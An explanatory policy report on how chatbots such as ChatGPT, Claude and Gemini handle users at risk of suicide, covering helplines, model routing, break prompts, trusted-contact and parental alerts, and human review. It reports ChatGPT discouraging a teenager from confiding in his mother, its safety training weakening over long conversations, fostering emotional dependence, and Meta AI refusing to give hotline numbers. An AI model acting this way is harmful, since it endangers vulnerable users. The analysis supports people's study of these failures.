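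OpenAI was explicit that it kept the police out of self-harm cases because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

There is a good argument for this policy, because some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts believing that no person will find out, and many would stop if they expected a police officer at the door. An unexpected visit can also frighten or endanger someone in a crisis, and current classifiers make enough errors that a large share of visits would be mistakes. Review by staff also reduces users' privacy, as the suicide prevention expert Shelby Rowe pointed out to eWeek. Rowe also doubted that AI understands distress well enough to recognize it and respond appropriately. If both concerns are correct, a provider has to either rely on AI's judgement or let a stranger read users' most private messages.

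Privacy explains why OpenAI didn't call the police, but not why nobody at the company read the conversation, since OpenAI was already willing to have staff read what users wrote about harming others. Without contacting anyone outside the company, a reviewer could have put Adam's account on stricter settings or stopped the model from discussing methods with him. Adam was also 16, and the usual case for keeping an adult's confidence is weaker when the alternative is telling a child's parents.

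In August 2025, OpenAI was "exploring" the idea of letting ChatGPT reach out to a contact on a user's behalf. It has since built alerts to parents and to contacts that adult users name in advance.

### Weakening in long conversations

In the same August post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, the model gives a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the conversation gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

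OpenAI didn't explain why this happens. A plausible reason is that a language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far. At the start of a chat there is little text to continue, so the model's training largely determines the reply. After several hundred messages, most of the text is the model's own warm and accommodating conversation with the user, and a sudden firm refusal fits poorly with it. If most of the safety training used short examples, the model would also have had little practice at refusing so late in a conversation.

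The Raines' lawyers note that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on one of OpenAI's single-prompt tests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% on a test with several rounds of conversation. A failure in more than a quarter of such conversations is alarming whatever the cause, but the two tests used different material, so some of the drop may come from harder questions.

It is less clear that long conversations explain what happened to Adam. The lawyers write that he had more than 300 "chats" a day by April and that he and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day at the peak. That is about two messages per chat, so "chat" here probably means one message and its reply. Neither figure shows how long any conversation lasted. If Adam kept one conversation going for weeks, OpenAI's explanation fits well. If he opened a new one most evenings, it is more likely that ChatGPT failed to take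 into account what he had written before, or gave unsafe answers early on. The transcripts would show which of these happened.

A separate classifier is more valuable in long conversations, where the model's own judgement becomes less reliable. A classifier that scores each message by itself can't see the rest of the conversation, which is usually a handicap, but it should keep working as the conversation grows because a message gets the same score whether it comes fifth or five-hundredth. OpenAI had classifiers of this kind as a backup to block replies, but by its own account they underrated the severity of some material, so both safeguards could fail in the same conversation.

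The family treats the admission as proof that OpenAI knowingly sold a defective product. OpenAI wrote only that it had learned of the problem "over time", and its post doesn't give a date. The family has a much stronger claim if OpenAI learned of the problem before April 2025 than if it learned from reading Adam's chats after his death.

### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied liability and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a news report, gives the fullest public account of the answer. OpenAI said that Adam had been at risk for years, broke the terms of use, got around the safeguards and ignored repeated advice to seek help, and that other people failed to respond to obvious signs of distress. The company also maintained that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing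 before release. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week.

Both sides appear to accept that Adam was suicidal long before he used ChatGPT. The family's complaint quotes him telling the chatbot that he had felt this way since he was about 11. This history makes it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But it doesn't help OpenAI explain why no one intervened, because Adam had told the chatbot about it, and such a history is a reason to take later messages more seriously.

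The argument based on the terms of use is weak. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its protections. They may matter for legal liability, but they did nothing as a safeguard, since OpenAI has not suggested that it ever tried to enforce them against Adam. Enforcing them would probably only have shut a suicidal boy out of the one place where he was talking about suicide.

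OpenAI's claim that Adam circumvented the safeguards depends on the exchange about fiction. "Circumvented" is fair if he invented a false reason to overcome the model's resistance, but the quoted exchange indicates that ChatGPT had already suggested creative writing as a possible reason, in which case he was accepting its suggestion. OpenAI says that the family's original complaint used selected portions of the chats that need more context, and the full transcripts may change this interpretation.

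The referrals are OpenAI's strongest argument. The Washington Post's analysis supports it, at least roughly, and so does what Adam's father saw in the chats. The referrals show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore Adam's distress, but they do not rebut the allegations about its other replies. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, responded that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

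OpenAI's argument that other people failed to notice obvious signs is also awkward for the company, because if the signs were that obvious, they were most obvious in the messages on its own servers. According to Edelson PC, Adam told ChatGPT that nobody else knew of his attempts and that he had tried to get his mother to notice a mark from one of them. A few days later, the firm says, ChatGPT advised him against opening up to her. If the quoted chats are complete, the people around him had far less information than ChatGPT did, and ChatGPT helped keep it that way.

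### Deaths with a different point of failure

Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI alleges that the chatbot never took even the first and easiest step of directing her son Sewell to a helpline. The company denied her allegations, as Tuquero reported, and later settled. Repeated hotline messages would have been an improvement on what she describes, though they were not enough for Adam, who received dozens.

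Zane Shamblin's trouble may have begun in messages that self-harm classifiers aren't built to detect. His family says that he first used ChatGPT for things like recipes and coursework, and that the exchanges became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He and the chatbot began telling each other "I love you", according to Tuquero. A self-harm classifier that flagged declarations of love would be useless, so a provider would have to monitor growing dependence as a separate risk. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only after Shamblin's death in July 2025.

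In the autumn of 2024, Laura Reiley noticed that her 29-year-old daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, was struggling. Rottenberg had left her job as a health policy analyst and spent a summer travelling, and was looking for work. She told her parents she was anxious and sleeping poorly. Before she died by suicide, she told only ChatGPT how bad things were, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

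Her parents were attentive and already worried, so a message that she might be in danger could have made a difference, but ChatGPT could not send one at the time. An alert to parents linked to a teenager's account would not have covered her, because she was an adult. OpenAI could have reached her family only with her prior agreement or by overriding her privacy. Someone who has hidden her distress from everyone she knows may well refuse to name a contact, and a company that overrides such refusals will lose the trust of other people who are hiding their distress.

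## Help offered inside the conversation: crisis lines, model switching and break prompts

Most of the help a chatbot offers a person at risk appears during the conversation. It may show the number of a crisis line, switch to a more careful model, or suggest a break. A provider can do all this without staff reading the conversation. But the user has to act on the help, and Adam Raine died by suicide despite receiving dozens of referrals.

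### Helplines in the reply and in a banner

The model may write a helpline number into its reply, or the app may display a fixed notice alongside it. In August 2025, OpenAI said it trained its model to make referrals. It said ChatGPT would send people outside the United States and the United Kingdom who expressed suicidal intent to findahelpline.com, an international directory.

A model can fit a referral to the conversation, for instance by suggesting a text line to a student whose flatmates would overhear a call, but it can also get the referral wrong. In a late 2025 test for The Verge, *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart, who was in London, told several chatbots about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a hotline. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave suitable British services, but Claude and Character.AI gave American ones. Meta AI repeatedly refused to answer,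 and when Hart left out the mention of self-harm, it listed services in Florida. Meta blamed a technical error, and after the fix its chatbot directed Hart to local services.

When asked, Claude could tell that Hart was in London, so it had the information it needed but didn't use it. Ashleigh Golden, chief clinical officer at a company that supports college students, told Hart that people in acute distress may not be able to sort out such a mistake and may give up.

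Usage limits can also prevent a chatbot from offering help. When a writer for CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis services, told an older version of Claude that they were suicidal and needed help right away, the app's only response was that they had reached their message limit.

If the helpline appears in a fixed banner, ordinary software can choose it from the user's location. When Hart retested Ash, the mental-health chatbot, its reply still gave the American line, but a new pop-up box showed the right British services.

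A crisis banner appears only if a classifier detects the risk. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an app maker's summary of published tests, Moen (2026) reports that a consumer health chatbot showed its banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) describes research that found chatbots were good at recognizing distress but often didn't direct users to help. It makes sense to use both banners and referrals by the model, so that each can cover for the other.

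The table shows the most recent arrangements each company or reporter has described. The descriptions for Meta AI and Character.AI are older, and their arrangements may have changed.

| Chatbot | What the user sees | What triggers it | Helplines | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Referral in the reply; "Help is available" message with one-click contact | Signs of distress in messages, or on pages open in OpenAI's Atlas browser | 988, Samaritans and other local services | May 2026 |
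| Claude | Referral in the reply; banner with helplines and a safety plan | Possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide | 988, Samaritans, Life Link in Japan and others | November 2026 |
| Gemini | "Help is available" panel; in a crisis, one-touch access by chat, call, text or website | Signs that someone needs mental-health information, or of a suicide or self-harm crisis | Local hotlines | April 2026 |
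| Meta AI | Helplines in the reply; for teenagers, a referral in place of a conversation | Messages about suicide or self-harm | Local services | Late 2025 |
| Character.AI | Pop-up link | Mentions of suicide or self-harm | The US lifeline | December 2024 |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Character.AI originally planned to show its pop-up in response to certain keywords. Such a rule will interrupt many tragic stories on a service built around invented characters.

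The banners also differ in how long they last. Once Claude's banner has appeared, it won't appear again for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Google keeps Gemini's crisis option visible for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's design interrupts a novelist writing about self-harm less, but a user who dismisses the banner after a vague remark and reveals a plan twenty minutes later would have to rely on what Claude writes. Google's choice seems better for anyone whose risk is rising. Anthropic could get most of the same benefit by showing the banner again within the two hours when a later message looks more serious.

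ThroughLine, which provides the helplines in Claude's banner, also supplies ChatGPT's local ones and runs findahelpline.com. ThroughLine claims in *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* that half the information on some commonly used helpline sites is out of date, though it has an interest in that figure because it sells the alternative. Still, keeping thousands of phone numbers current is tedious, and it is reasonable for chatbot companies to pay a specialist to do it. But with a shared supplier, one wrong entry could mislead users of two of the largest chatbots.

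### Whether people use the number

No chatbot provider appears to have published how many users tap on a helpline, let alone how many get through or feel better afterwards. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's help page both tell users that research shows crisis counselling reduces distress. That is probably true, but most of the studies measure how callers feel at the start and end of a call, without a comparison group. They also cover only people who had already decided to get in touch.

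Some evidence from outside chatbots suggests that publicizing a crisis line leads more people to call it. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the national helpline's phone number. Researchers later estimated that calls rose by about 7%, or nearly 10,000, over the 34 days when the song received the most attention. But the song is about a caller who decides to live, which may be far more persuasive than a phone number in a box. Search engines and social networks have displayed such boxes for years, but there is little public evidence on how many people call because of them.

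The test in the setting most like a chatbot took place on a peer-support app run by Koko, now the nonprofit behind the safety plan in Claude's banner. A classifier picked out users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app offered them crisis services. Only about 22% said they were very likely to use the services. The most common reasons against using them were that users just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

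Researchers randomly assigned some of these users to a short automated exchange about whatever was holding them back. In results published in 2019, this group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service when asked a few hours later. Only about 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions, so the true effect could be quite different. Still, the trial suggests that most people in a crisis won't act on a phone number alone. It also suggests that more of them will if they get a little help with the obstacle, and a chatbot is well suited to giving that help.

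Providers could easily learn more about how users respond to the helpline banner. They can't see what a user tells a helpline, but they can count taps, and they could randomly vary the banner's wording to find out which version gets the most. California will start collecting legally required counts of referrals in July 2027 (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), but these won't show how many people followed the referrals.

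If the banners worked very well, helplines might struggle to keep up. Roughly 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If one in ten of them contacted a helpline, that would be 120,000 contacts a week. Google has promised helplines around the world $30 million over three years, which would be about $1.60 per contact at that rate.

### When the same number keeps coming up

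Some people feel dismissed when a chatbot gives them a phone number, especially if it does so repeatedly. They have finally said how bad things are, and the reply sounds like a request to talk to someone else. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hart that simply flashing a number is a "passive response".

Clinicians usually advise continuing to refer the person, but in a different way. A good counsellor would acknowledge what the person said, ask what makes calling hard, and offer an option that avoids that difficulty. Another person has to be involved at some point, because a chatbot can't stay with someone through the night or remove something dangerous from the house. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that suicide prevention experts regard human connection as critical.

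Suppose a woman has ignored the crisis line number twice. If she is afraid that the helpline will tell her family, the model can explain that helplines generally keep conversations confidential unless they see an immediate and serious risk. If she can't face speaking, it can suggest a text service. If she called last month and it didn't help, it can ask which friend she would least mind waking. These are all still referrals, but they sound much less dismissive because they respond to what she has said. It is hard for a provider to get the model to do this late in a long conversation, when its training is least reliable.

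A safety plan is another option for someone who won't call a crisis line. Koko's version takes about five minutes and asks the user to list their warning signs, things that help them cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. The user doesn't need an account, and Koko receives no information from Claude.

In a study of American veterans who came to emergency departments, those who made such a plan with staff and then received follow-up calls had about 45% fewer suicidal behaviours over six months than patients at comparison hospitals. An anonymous form provides neither staff support nor follow-up calls, so its benefit is probably smaller. Anthropic also advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier, which makes it less useful to someone who first sees the banner during a crisis.

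### Switching to a more careful model

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon switch some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) gives the example of a conversation with signs of acute distress. A router, software that picks a model for each message, would send it to a reasoning model.

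Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had trained its own with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety rules and has it reason about how they apply. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed the rules more consistently than other models and were harder to persuade to break them. Both strengths matter when earlier messages make a harmless-looking question dangerous.

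OpenAI's published results compare the models but don't measure the effect of switching between them. OpenAI reported that clinicians who judged answers to difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Moving a distressed GPT-4o user to the newer model should therefore have helped, provided the router recognized the distress. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the router recognized it.

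Users began to notice the switching in September 2025, and many disliked it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system could switch models whenever a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this trigger was much wider than acute distress. Turley also said that the system switched one message at a time and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

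Paying subscribers complained that OpenAI was overriding their choice of model. They couldn't turn the switching off and often couldn't tell when it had happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber described getting stuck on a more restricted model whatever the topic, and suspected a bug.

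Users had a strong complaint about not being told when the model switched, because OpenAI could easily have labelled the replies. The case for letting users opt out is weaker, since the people most attached to GPT-4o may have included some of those it served worst. But the broad trigger caused problems even for people who were never at risk. Someone who mentions her father's funeral and sees the chatbot's manner suddenly change may conclude that she said something wrong.

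OpenAI soon stopped using reasoning models to answer distressed users. On 3 October 2025, it announced that an updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, now handled their messages as well as the reasoning model did. The router would send these users to GPT-5 Instant so they would get an answer sooner.

On 11 December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for people on its Free and Go plans, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. This also ended distress routing for them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI justified the change by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. The change was probably less serious than it sounds, because the router had already been sending distressed users to an Instant model since October,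 and free users now had a newer one by default.

The router stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers, but it is unclear whether it still switches models in response to distress. OpenAI's May 2026 description of how it handles sensitive conversations, published after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT, covered improved training and safety summaries but didn't mention switching models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list a default GPT-6 model for each plan and don't mention distress routing either. OpenAI may have decided that it no longer needed a separate model once the default models handled distress well. If so, that would be an improvement, because a careful default model also protects people whose distress a router would miss.

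### Break prompts

As part of its response to the death of Sewell Setzer, Character.AI announced a reminder for users who had been chatting for an hour. By December 2024 the plan covered users of all ages, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The company also intended to stop teenagers from dismissing the reminder, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). It later decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s.

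ChatGPT's break prompt arrived on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued. The message shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither offers to end the session. OpenAI didn't say how long a user has to chat before the message appears, and said it would keep adjusting the timing. In May 2026, OpenAI still listed break suggestions among ChatGPT's safeguards, but only "in some situations".

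OpenAI's August break reminder has the heading "Just checking in", which the company also uses for messages about possible distress. A user who has learned to dismiss the break reminder could easily dismiss a message about distress without reading it.

No provider appears to have published results for its break prompts, and similar reminders elsewhere have had small effects. TikTok's prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal figures that became public in 2024 in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company.

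Gambling researchers have studied pop-up messages more closely. At one online casino, a message after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row made players several times more likely to stop at that point, but fewer than one in a hundred did. A later version that encouraged players to think about their own gambling roughly doubled the share who stopped. Video games have also shown break reminders for years, but there is little good evidence on whether players follow them.

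Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. In an American experiment published in 2022, people who could set daily limits on their phone apps in advance used those apps about 16% less. A chatbot could similarly let a user decide in the afternoon that it should stop at midnight. The limit would need an exception for people at risk of suicide, because it might otherwise cut them off in the middle of a crisis.

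A timer is also a poor way to find people in danger. It will interrupt a programmer during a long session but won't reach someone who opens the app for five minutes to write a goodbye letter. For a person who is alone and suicidal, a break from the chatbot could be harmful unless they have someone else to turn to, so it would be better if the prompt asked who that could be.

A model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. A break does not solve this if the user later continues the same chat, because the model still receives the same long conversation as input.

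## Human review and alerts to other people

Crisis lines, model switching and break prompts all leave it to the user to involve another person. Since September 2025, OpenAI has sometimes involved someone itself, at first for teenagers and later for adults. A false alarm then does far more harm than an unneeded banner, because a stranger has read a private conversation and a relative or friend has heard that something is badly wrong.

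### How Trusted Contact works

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts. The user names one other adult in the settings. The user must give this person's email address and can add a phone number, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

The contact receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user has to pick somebody else. OpenAI has nobody to alert until someone accepts.

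After that, automated systems look for conversations where the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern. In its May announcement, OpenAI wrote "self-harm" where its help page now has "suicide". If the change was intentional, the feature may no longer cover people who injure themselves without wanting to die.

When the systems find such a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to that person. OpenAI promises that the feature's reviewers see a conversation only after the user has received this notice. Telling users first is honest, and some will then reach out to the contact themselves. But the notice also warns users who don't want to be stopped, and they may say they were joking or close the app. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't say whether removing the contact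 after the notice cancels the alert.

A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour, but it hasn't published how long reviews actually take.

If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. The message gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and encourages the contact to check in. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the recipient to ask plainly about suicide, avoid guilt and offer to call a crisis line together. It also advises calling the emergency services if the person has a plan or can't stay safe. OpenAI adds that contacts are not responsible for keeping the person safe, though a close relative may find that hard to believe.

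A woman who receives an alert about her brother can't tell from it whether he made a bleak remark or plans to harm himself tonight. Leaving out the chat protects his privacy and is probably why many people would agree to the feature at all. OpenAI could still mark an alert as urgent without quoting the conversation.

Relying on one contact is a bigger weakness. The contact may be asleep, or may be a partner who has just left the user. If the user gave only an email address, the alert may sit unread until morning. A second contact and a required phone number would fix much of this with little loss of privacy. OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone and says it is not an emergency service.

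### Few users may know about it

A user has to know about Trusted Contact and set it up before a crisis. When NPR looked into this in September 2026, neither the reporter nor her editor had seen it mentioned in ChatGPT. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked the chatbot about the feature, it suggested she was thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only when pressed. Trusted Contact also didn't work in voice conversations, although OpenAI said it was working on that.

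OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when a user seems suicidal and very distressed. That is a poor time to ask someone to set it up. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset, and a contact who takes two days to accept the invitation can't help the user that night.

The company told NPR there was "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers. It hasn't said how many alerts it has sent to trusted contacts, how many were mistaken, or how often reviewers decided against sending one, so outsiders can't tell how many people the feature reaches.

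### Alerts to parents

The alerts to parents came first, in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. They cover only teenagers whose accounts a parent has linked. To link an account, the parent emails a request that the teenager has to accept, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025). If ChatGPT detects possible distress, a human reviewer decides whether to alert the parent. As with Trusted Contact, the parent cannot read the conversation.

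When OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT, it accepted that some alerts would be false alarms because it thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*). It also expected alerts to arrive hours after a conversation, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*.

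In the autumn of 2025, testers at Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Warnings took from 24 to more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account, and some never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Common Sense Media concluded that a delay of more than 24 hours would be too late in a real crisis.

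A year later, in October 2026, Common Sense Media's testing arm reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that parents might get no alert at all. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a total of two alerts across 450 prompts. OpenAI disputed the findings.

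The figure of two in 450 may be less bad than it sounds, because a parent needs only one alert about a child in danger and some of the 450 prompts may not have warranted any. The result for the new accounts is much harder to excuse, because the testers said explicitly what a frightened teenager might say only once.

The Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, OpenAI may be waiting for repeated signs to avoid false alarms. Waiting is defensible for vague remarks, but OpenAI has said it would rather alert a parent than stay silent, and waiting would mean no alert for a teenager who discloses a plan on her first day. Alternatively, OpenAI's systems may have treated a burst of explicit messages on a new account as a test. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its alert rule in general terms.

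Parents get no alerts about a teenager whose account isn't linked to theirs, as Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out. Most teenagers may be in this position. The group's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the controls, again without giving a number. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT that October. Regular reports of this kind could give the share of teenage accounts with a linked parent, the number of alerts, the typical delay and the share of alerts that parents considered mistaken.

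### How much reviewers can read

A very large service produces more cases than any plausible team could read. For example, applying OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to 1.2 billion weekly users gives 1.8 million people a week. Reviewing each person once would mean handling about 10,700 cases an hour, day and night. At five minutes a case, that would require almost 900 reviewers working at any moment, or about 3,750 full-time staff.

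That assumes a perfect classifier. If only one flag in three were right, the load would triple.

If the company had 300 full-time reviewers spread evenly over the week, about 71 would be on duty at a time, and together they could review roughly 860 cases an hour. With 10,700 cases arriving each hour, nearly 9,900 would be waiting after the first hour, and the last person in the queue would wait more than 11 hours. By the end of the first day, the wait would be over 11 days. A team this far behind would help almost nobody, because urgent cases would wait in the same queue as the rest.

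To keep up, the company would have to send reviewers no more than about 8% of these cases, or one weekly user in 8,300. The threshold for review must therefore be far higher than the threshold for showing a helpline banner. The company can show a banner to all 1.8 million people, and to several million others who turn out to be fine, at almost no expense. Each mistaken review uses five minutes of reviewer time that someone else may badly need, and exposes a private conversation for no benefit.

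Raising the cut-off on a classifier's score wouldn't be enough, because the top 8% would be the messages most plainly about suicide, and reviewers could miss an understated goodbye. A slower model that reads the whole conversation and looks for a plan, intent and timing would be a much better way to choose what reviewers see.

Trusted Contact reviewers have fewer cases to decide because an alert is possible only when the user has named someone. If one in a hundred of the people in this illustration had a contact, reviewers would face about 107 cases an hour, which nine people on duty could handle. A one-hour target may be realistic because few people use the feature. OpenAI should probably offer it to everyone at sign-up, but would then need many more reviewers or a stricter filter.

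The limited outside evidence on OpenAI's staffing suggests that it has too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. One critic told Engadget it was hard to imagine that the company had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly. The focus of the searches was also a problem for part of 2025, when OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

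### Police and emergency services

OpenAI has kept two separate policies on calling the police, one for threats to other people and one for self-harm.

| Date | Threats to others | Risk of self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Possible referral if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm | No referral, for privacy |
| September 2025 | No change announced | Possible referral for a child in danger whose parents OpenAI can't reach |
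| April 2026 | Referral when the risk is imminent and credible | Crisis resources and, for linked teenagers, alerts to parents; police not mentioned |
| May 2026 | No change announced | Alerts to an adult's chosen contact |

The exception for children came within weeks of the original rule. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors* covered the plan. Its *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said alerting the authorities may be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any change to its August 2025 position on adults. With Trusted Contact, it leaves a friend or relative to decide whether to call the emergency services.

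Alerting a friend and letting them decide what to do may be sensible. A friend knows where the person lives, can phone first, and can hear whether he sounds drunk or calm. A company may know little more than a rough location and an email address. But the friend has to decide without having seen the conversation that the reviewer read.

OpenAI has explained much more about its threshold for violence, and the Tumbler Ridge case shows how such a threshold can fail. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but had not reported it to the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026) noted that families of the victims sued the company.

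In April 2026, OpenAI described its criteria for referral as "flexible", because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. It also wrote that it notifies the police when the risk is imminent and credible. The August 2025 post had said only that it "may" refer such cases. Staff investigate the more serious cases in depth using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

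Clinicians ask similar questions about suicide: how, with what, and when. A rule that requires all three answers will miss people who don't disclose one of them, while a looser rule will catch more of them but produce more mistaken reports. Many people would accept that trade-off for violence, but it is much less favourable for suicide. The American 988 line has said that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to an emergency dispatch, and its counsellors talk to the caller first. If chatbot reviewers requested dispatches for 2% of 1.8 million people, they would send police or ambulances on 36,000 visits a week without ever having spoken to the people concerned.

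Of the other providers, Meta has gone furthest towards contacting emergency services. It is building alerts to first responders for its chatbot. Its chief executive said in 2018 that Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Google's general policy on government requests lets it give an agency information to prevent a death, and mentions suicide prevention as an example, but that is different from monitoring Gemini for people to report. As Google and Anthropic describe their chatbots' safeguards, the automatic response to a user at risk is an on-screen referral.

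### Whether to tell anyone

Sophie Rottenberg's death is a strong argument for alerts, because she had told only ChatGPT how bad things were. NPR reported that even her therapist did not know she was suicidal. ChatGPT suggested 988, but it is unclear whether she called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues that someone who intends to die needs to reach a human trained in assessing suicide risk. A friend who receives an alert may not have that training, but can drive the person to someone who does.

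The privacy objection arises well before any alert, because software has to scan the conversations of everyone the system protects to find the few people in danger. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raised this objection as soon as OpenAI described its reviews in 2025. After the scan, a person reads what the user wrote, perhaps about an affair, an abortion or a crime. Altman has called privacy in the use of AI "extremely important" but would put safety first for teenagers, according to WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*. As a compromise, OpenAI asks adults for consent in advance.

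An alert can also make things worse at home. If a boy is suicidal because his father beats him, a message to his father is dangerous even without a transcript, since the father will demand to know what his son told the chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring a way for teenagers to name another trusted contact, with parental oversight. That could help a boy who would rather talk to his aunt, though not much if his father had to approve her. Reviewers read the conversation before deciding whether to send an alert, so they can at least notice when a parent is the danger, and they need clear instructions for that case.

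Police visits carry their own risks. Officers may arrive armed, may know only that someone is suicidal, and may take the person to hospital by force. Some people will be grateful afterwards, but others will learn never to mention suicide again. In some countries, attempting suicide is still a crime. These are good reasons to call the police only when the danger is specific and immediate and nobody closer can get there.

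The hardest objection to measure is that people will stop confiding in chatbots that may alert someone else. In an interview with Northeastern Global News, Cansu Canca, an ethicist at Northeastern University, questioned whether any teenager would willingly use a chatbot that might report to their parents. Some evidence from medicine suggests she is partly right. In an American experiment published in 1997, 46.5% of teenagers whom a doctor had assured of confidentiality were willing to disclose sensitive matters such as mental health problems, compared with 39% of those who were told nothing about confidentiality. By that measure, about one in six of the teenagers who would talk if promised confidentiality would not talk without that promise, while the rest still would.

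Suppose alerts drove away 15 of every 100 suicidal users who would have confided in a chatbot, and brought a friend or parent to 10 of the rest. If the alerts are prompt and mostly correct, I expect those 10 contacts to do more good than the 15 lost conversations would have done, because a chatbot's referral often doesn't lead to help. If the alerts arrive two days late, they clearly do less good than the lost conversations would have, because users still know they may be reported but nobody reaches them in time.

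Consent addresses many of these concerns. An adult who has chosen her own contact has agreed to the review, has picked someone safe and has less reason to hide what she feels. Whiteside's organisation, Now Matters Now, runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts. Earlier in 2026, members told it they wanted an option like this, which they could set up while thinking clearly.

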